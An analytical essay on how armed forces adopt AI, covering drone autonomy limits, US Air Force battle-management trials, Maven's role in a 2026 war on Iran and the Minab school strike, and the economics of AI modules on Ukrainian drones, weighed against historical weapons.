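| Sort intelligence quickly enough | A language model raised the number of targets staff could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000 | The information may be years old |
| Control many drones at once | By August 2026 some Ukrainian operators each guided several | Every group still needs a pilot |
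| Recognise decoys and unfamiliar objects | Little, on small drones | The best models that fit on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Reason about a situation aboard a small drone | Little outside simulations and demonstrations | Decisions take too long for combat |

General AI models have improved faster than fielded weapons, partly because they can run in data centres, with as many chips and as much electricity as their owners can afford. Staff in a distant headquarters can use them over a network, but a small drone has to carry its own computer and battery. Larger aircraft have more room, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy is close for machines such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that will accompany fighters. A doubt about AI that is still correct for a $500 drone can therefore be out of date for the models used in a headquarters.

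Lack of data is another obstacle for AI weapons. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still relies on people to guide them out of difficult situations. No army has that much data from a battlefield where it hasn't fought yet.

An enemy can also restore a limit that military AI had overcome. Software that recognises tanks today may miss them once the enemy changes how they look, whereas a carrier plane that could lift a heavier bomb in 1942 could still lift it in 1943. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data.

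The doubters do worse on the second test. Steckler's figures for how many AI-guided drones reach their targets date from March 2025, well over a year before the study came out. Plummer wants AI to be reliable, mature and decisive before the armed forces reorganise around it, but gives no number for any of these. A doubter could name the share of drones that would have to find and hit a target under jamming without a pilot's help.

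Some claims are also hard to compare over time. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company that sells the $300 modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". By August, Arquilla was describing operators who each guide several drones. Both accounts can be right, because one person guiding several drones is different from drones coordinating among themselves.

### The planning trials at Nellis

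The US Air Force ran three short experiments in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see whether software could help people manage a battle. In the first, in June, average decision time fell to about a seventh, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* (2026).

*Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second experiment, machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that not all of the machines' attack plans would have worked. Someone therefore has to check them. If an officer needs one minute for each plan, checking 30 plans that took ten seconds to produce takes half an hour.

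The third trial, in September, is the most informative because it measured quality as well as speed. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's official account. Six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled navy ship.

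People typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. The software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. The organisers saw no invented facts, the fault Plummer complained about.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under time pressure and gave them unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their normal systems. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data, which people often forgot or misremembered.

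The pressure was fair, since staff in a war are under pressure too. But because the work was unfamiliar, the comparison suggests only that software can beat people at problems outside their training, which a war is likely to produce. It does not suggest that software would beat experienced staff at their usual jobs.

The developers of the best tool had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the tool could use. The time of under a minute does not include this work, which somebody would have to keep doing in a war as the data changed.

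The 97 percent score also belongs to the best of seven tools. If seven equally good tools each drew up 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being workable, the top score would average about 93 percent by luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, but a force that bought the top-scoring tool should expect it to score somewhat lower next time.

Drawing up options was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning method. If every step took the same time, a tool that did one of them instantly would shorten the process by less than 8 percent. None of the tools was ready for use. The scoring also measured whether a plan respected constraints such as fuel and available forces, not whether it would have beaten an enemy who reacted.

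Even so, this trial had a human comparison group and could have gone the other way. The Pentagon's drone competition also produced an awkward result for American industry. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Its drone was connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, so it didn't need autonomy to deal with jamming.

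The Pentagon has weakened its ability to run more demanding trials. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its independent testing office, created in 1983, by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent.

Ukraine uses much quicker tests and can approve a new drone in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it". This approach is sensible for a cheap drone whose failure is obvious, but it is less suitable for software that recommends targets, because people may not notice a bad recommendation until after the strike.

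### Eight barriers and one drone

The fourth test, whether a force judges a weapon together with the organisation it needs, best separated good judgement from bad in the historical cases. Steckler's study is useful here because it follows one use of AI, *autonomous drones*, through every stage of adoption. These drones navigate, decide and carry out complex tasks without human control. The study also considers what a major war against an equal opponent would change.

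| Barrier | American example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power | More money and talent, but no certain solution |
| Culture | Helicopter units treated drones as assistants | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | A programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025 had delivered hundreds | Much faster decisions |
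| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | One manufacturer puts the cost of building drones in America at 100 times that of its rivals | Shortages of batteries, rare earths and simple chips remain |
| Testing | A robot helicopter took seven years from contract to clearance | Faster tests, with some minimum of safety |
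| Integration | New drones arrived without new doctrine | Still difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some delay while people must approve strikes |

The Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows how several of these barriers combine. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. A commander said the pairing raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, which would cut failures from one in five to as few as one in twenty.

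From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that infantry brigades had used for reconnaissance. It assigned the Shadows to helicopter units and wanted their operators to think like attack pilots. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were also too busy to manage it. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the Shadow, but aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

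The Army continued the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. The Army later announced that the programme would end, but months after that, in 2024, it was still publishing praise for the idea.

The Army bought drones here but put them in the wrong units, much as the British did when they split machine guns among battalions. It had the added problem of rewarding officers for reporting success, so bad news could not reach the people who needed it.

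Steckler counts autonomous drones among the hardest challenges, so the study probably overstates how slowly software alone will spread. Even some drones spread quickly. A small American company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to copy Iran's Shahed, and the copy was flying in combat less than a year later. But adopting a cheap attack drone requires less reorganisation than sharing a headquarters' work with machines.

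*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) considers what that second kind of change would involve. Armies have large staffs to divide up the information in a war, because no commander can absorb it all. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options within seconds. Richards and Arrington think headquarters could therefore need fewer people to assemble information, which would make them easier to move and hide. But a smaller headquarters might also fail if a network link broke or an important officer died.

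One proposal is for the Pentagon to choose one headquarters and experiment with its staffing, much as Joseph Reeves did with the crew of the *Langley*. This would cost little, but nobody has done it yet, and the United States has mostly added AI to staffs it designed for people. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* likewise treats integration rather than invention as the real test.

### Maven in the war on Iran

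The 2026 war on Iran was the first large test of this arrangement. The United States relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the system identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them.

The attack began on 28 February and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total reached 13,000 after a month, but Steckler says it took 38 days. Steckler's date fits better with the government's figure of 11,000 on day 32 (Democracy Now!, 2026), as both totals work out at about 340 targets a day.

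The first day's pace was about three times the later average, but it is weak evidence of what Maven can do, because planners had time to prepare the opening attack and some of the targets had been in American databases for years. The later average is probably a better guide to a long campaign. There was no similar campaign without AI for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the pace was due to Maven.

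It is clearer that the pace did not bring victory. By late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The software produced as many targets as possible, but people had to judge whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

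### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Steckler puts the toll above 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

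Many people immediately blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, citing its own sources, that humans were responsible. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), a Russian state broadcaster's summary of Bloomberg's reporting in June, gives a more specific account. Years before the war, an American analyst had noticed that the site, which the United States listed as military, had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no connection to the official targeting database, so commanders never learned that the building was a school.

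In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who blamed the strike on an Iranian school on old intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports all these causes, but its headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

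These explanations are compatible. The database may have been wrong, Maven may have recommended a target from it, and a person may have approved the recommendation without enough time or staff to check it. The analyst's warning resembles the radar report from Opana on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack. In both cases, someone had the right information, but the organisation had no reliable way to get it to the people making the decision.

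The United States made a similar mistake without such software in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI may change how often such mistakes happen. If one target in 1,000 is wrong for reasons the software can't detect, a force making 340 strikes a day would hit a wrong target about once every three days. If a force ever struck 5,000 targets a day, it would hit five wrong ones a day and have less time to check each target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* therefore argues that analysts need to know when to question the software.

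The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late October, so it is still unknown how much Maven was to blame. The investigation started in March, and members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. The most useful details would be whether Maven showed how old its information was and how long anyone spent checking the target.

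### What AI adds to Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones make more than 95 percent of the country's battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This is strong evidence that drones matter, but weak evidence that AI does. Ukraine has been using about 9,000 drones a day, and Steckler finds that hand-flown drones vastly outnumber those with some autonomy.

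The best available measure of AI's own effect is a March 2025 estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank that Steckler cites. It estimated that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The table shows what $1 million would buy, using the middle of each range and a price of $500 for a simple drone. It also includes the Switchblade, an American attack drone that costs roughly $100,000, on the generous assumption that every one reaches its target.

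| Drone | Price | Number bought | Number that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade | $100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Simple drone | $500 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Simple drone with a $300 AI module | $800 | 1,250 | about 940 |

On these figures, the lower price multiplies the number of arrivals by 30, and AI multiplies it by a further factor of about three. The comparison is rough because a Switchblade does a different job from a $500 drone. But it suggests that most of the change in Ukraine is due to price, although AI also makes a substantial difference.

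AI's share could be smaller. The British study that Greenwood cites found that 20 to 40 percent of Ukraine's drones reached their targets in 2024. At 30 percent, the simple drones would arrive 600 times, and the module would multiply that by only 1.6. A drone that reaches its target may still miss it, and a fibre-optic cable can defeat jamming without any AI.

The saving in people may matter more than the saving in money. Getting 300 drones to their targets takes 2,000 flights at the lower success rate but only 400 at the higher one. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and new pilots need about three months to become even minimally effective.

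The fifth test is whether a force learns from other countries' wars, and the American record on it is mixed. The Pentagon turned down an offer of Ukrainian help against Iranian drones, then asked for that help once it was fighting Iran. American officers have noticed Ukraine's drones, just as their predecessors noticed the machine guns in Manchuria, but they were slower to act on what they saw.

### Five readings of the evidence

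The United States names AI's limits, measures some of them and runs a few fair trials, but does poorly on organisation, so it looks more like the British Army with machine guns than the US Navy with early carriers. The resemblance is strongest in headquarters, where AI has spread quickly but staff structures have barely changed, and in the case of the Shadow.

The machine gun changed little between the Russo-Japanese War and 1914, so armies had ten years to study a stable weapon. If an army reorganises around today's AI, the software may change before the new units are ready. The machine gun is also a poor guide to Ukraine, which set up a separate drone force during its war with Russia.

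The aircraft carrier offers a more flexible comparison. Doubts raised about planning software in the summer of 2025 already looked weaker that September, much as doubts about the *Langley* did once it could fly 22 planes. This is a reason to treat every doubt as temporary and check it often. But the main limits on carriers were all eventually overcome, and no one can yet say the same of those facing AI on small drones. The rail gun also improved in trials, but its remaining faults ended the programme.

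The guided bomb is currently the closest match for AI in targeting and drones. The announced speeds and scores leave out important conditions, as the manufacturers' claims did in 1991, but the gains that remain after accounting for them are too large to dismiss. The winning tool at Nellis had help with its data but still did well, which a sceptic could easily miss.

Military AI differs in an important way from guided bombs, which improved one easily measured thing, accuracy, after which the next shortage was good intelligence. At Minab, the intelligence existed, but the faster system did not use it. AI may be moving the bottleneck from finding targets to checking them.

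The comparison with electricity fits the breadth of AI's military uses. Language models now help with documents, planning and targeting, while older, narrower AI that recognises objects in images helps to guide drones. If planning has 13 steps, the large gains will come only when software and staff have changed most of them. Steckler's eight barriers also suggest a long delay. The speed of some recent adoption counts against this comparison. Ukraine approves drones in weeks, and Maven took nine years from the start of development in 2017 to reach a central role in a war. But these are single uses, and radio also spread quickly in a few places long before it changed whole armed forces.

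Arquilla's account of the Iran war supports the bleakest reading, that AI is another failed promise. Maven in 2026 resembles Igloo White, the sensor network that counted thousands of destroyed trucks while North Vietnam kept its supplies moving. In both cases, computers helped the United States hit more targets, but it did not get what it wanted from the war. This is good evidence against the belief that faster bombing wins wars, but much weaker evidence against AI, since the methods of Igloo White later succeeded in the Gulf War. AI also helps Ukraine with the more modest task of getting drones past jammers.

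### Where AI differs from all of them

Unlike a machine gun, AI software can change every few months, sometimes without any action by the force that uses it. This helps a force catch up quickly, but it also means that trial results go out of date sooner. A commander who tested a tool in June may be using a version with different strengths and faults by September.

Software also makes the same mistake in many places, whereas machine guns rarely all jammed at once. If two staffs work independently and each overlooks a particular kind of error one time in 100, both will overlook it only one time in 10,000. If both overlook it because they rely on the same model, the second staff may add almost no protection.

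Unlike the historical weapons, Maven can recommend what to attack. Radar came closest to this because it showed what was there, but people in the filter room decided what the information meant. A busy officer may find it easier to accept Maven's recommendation than to investigate it, so an army can formally keep a human in charge while the machine makes most of the judgements.

A navy that bought a carrier in the 1920s did not need the builder's continuing consent to send it to war, but the companies that make the most capable AI models can object to how armed forces use them. Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse after employees protested in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.
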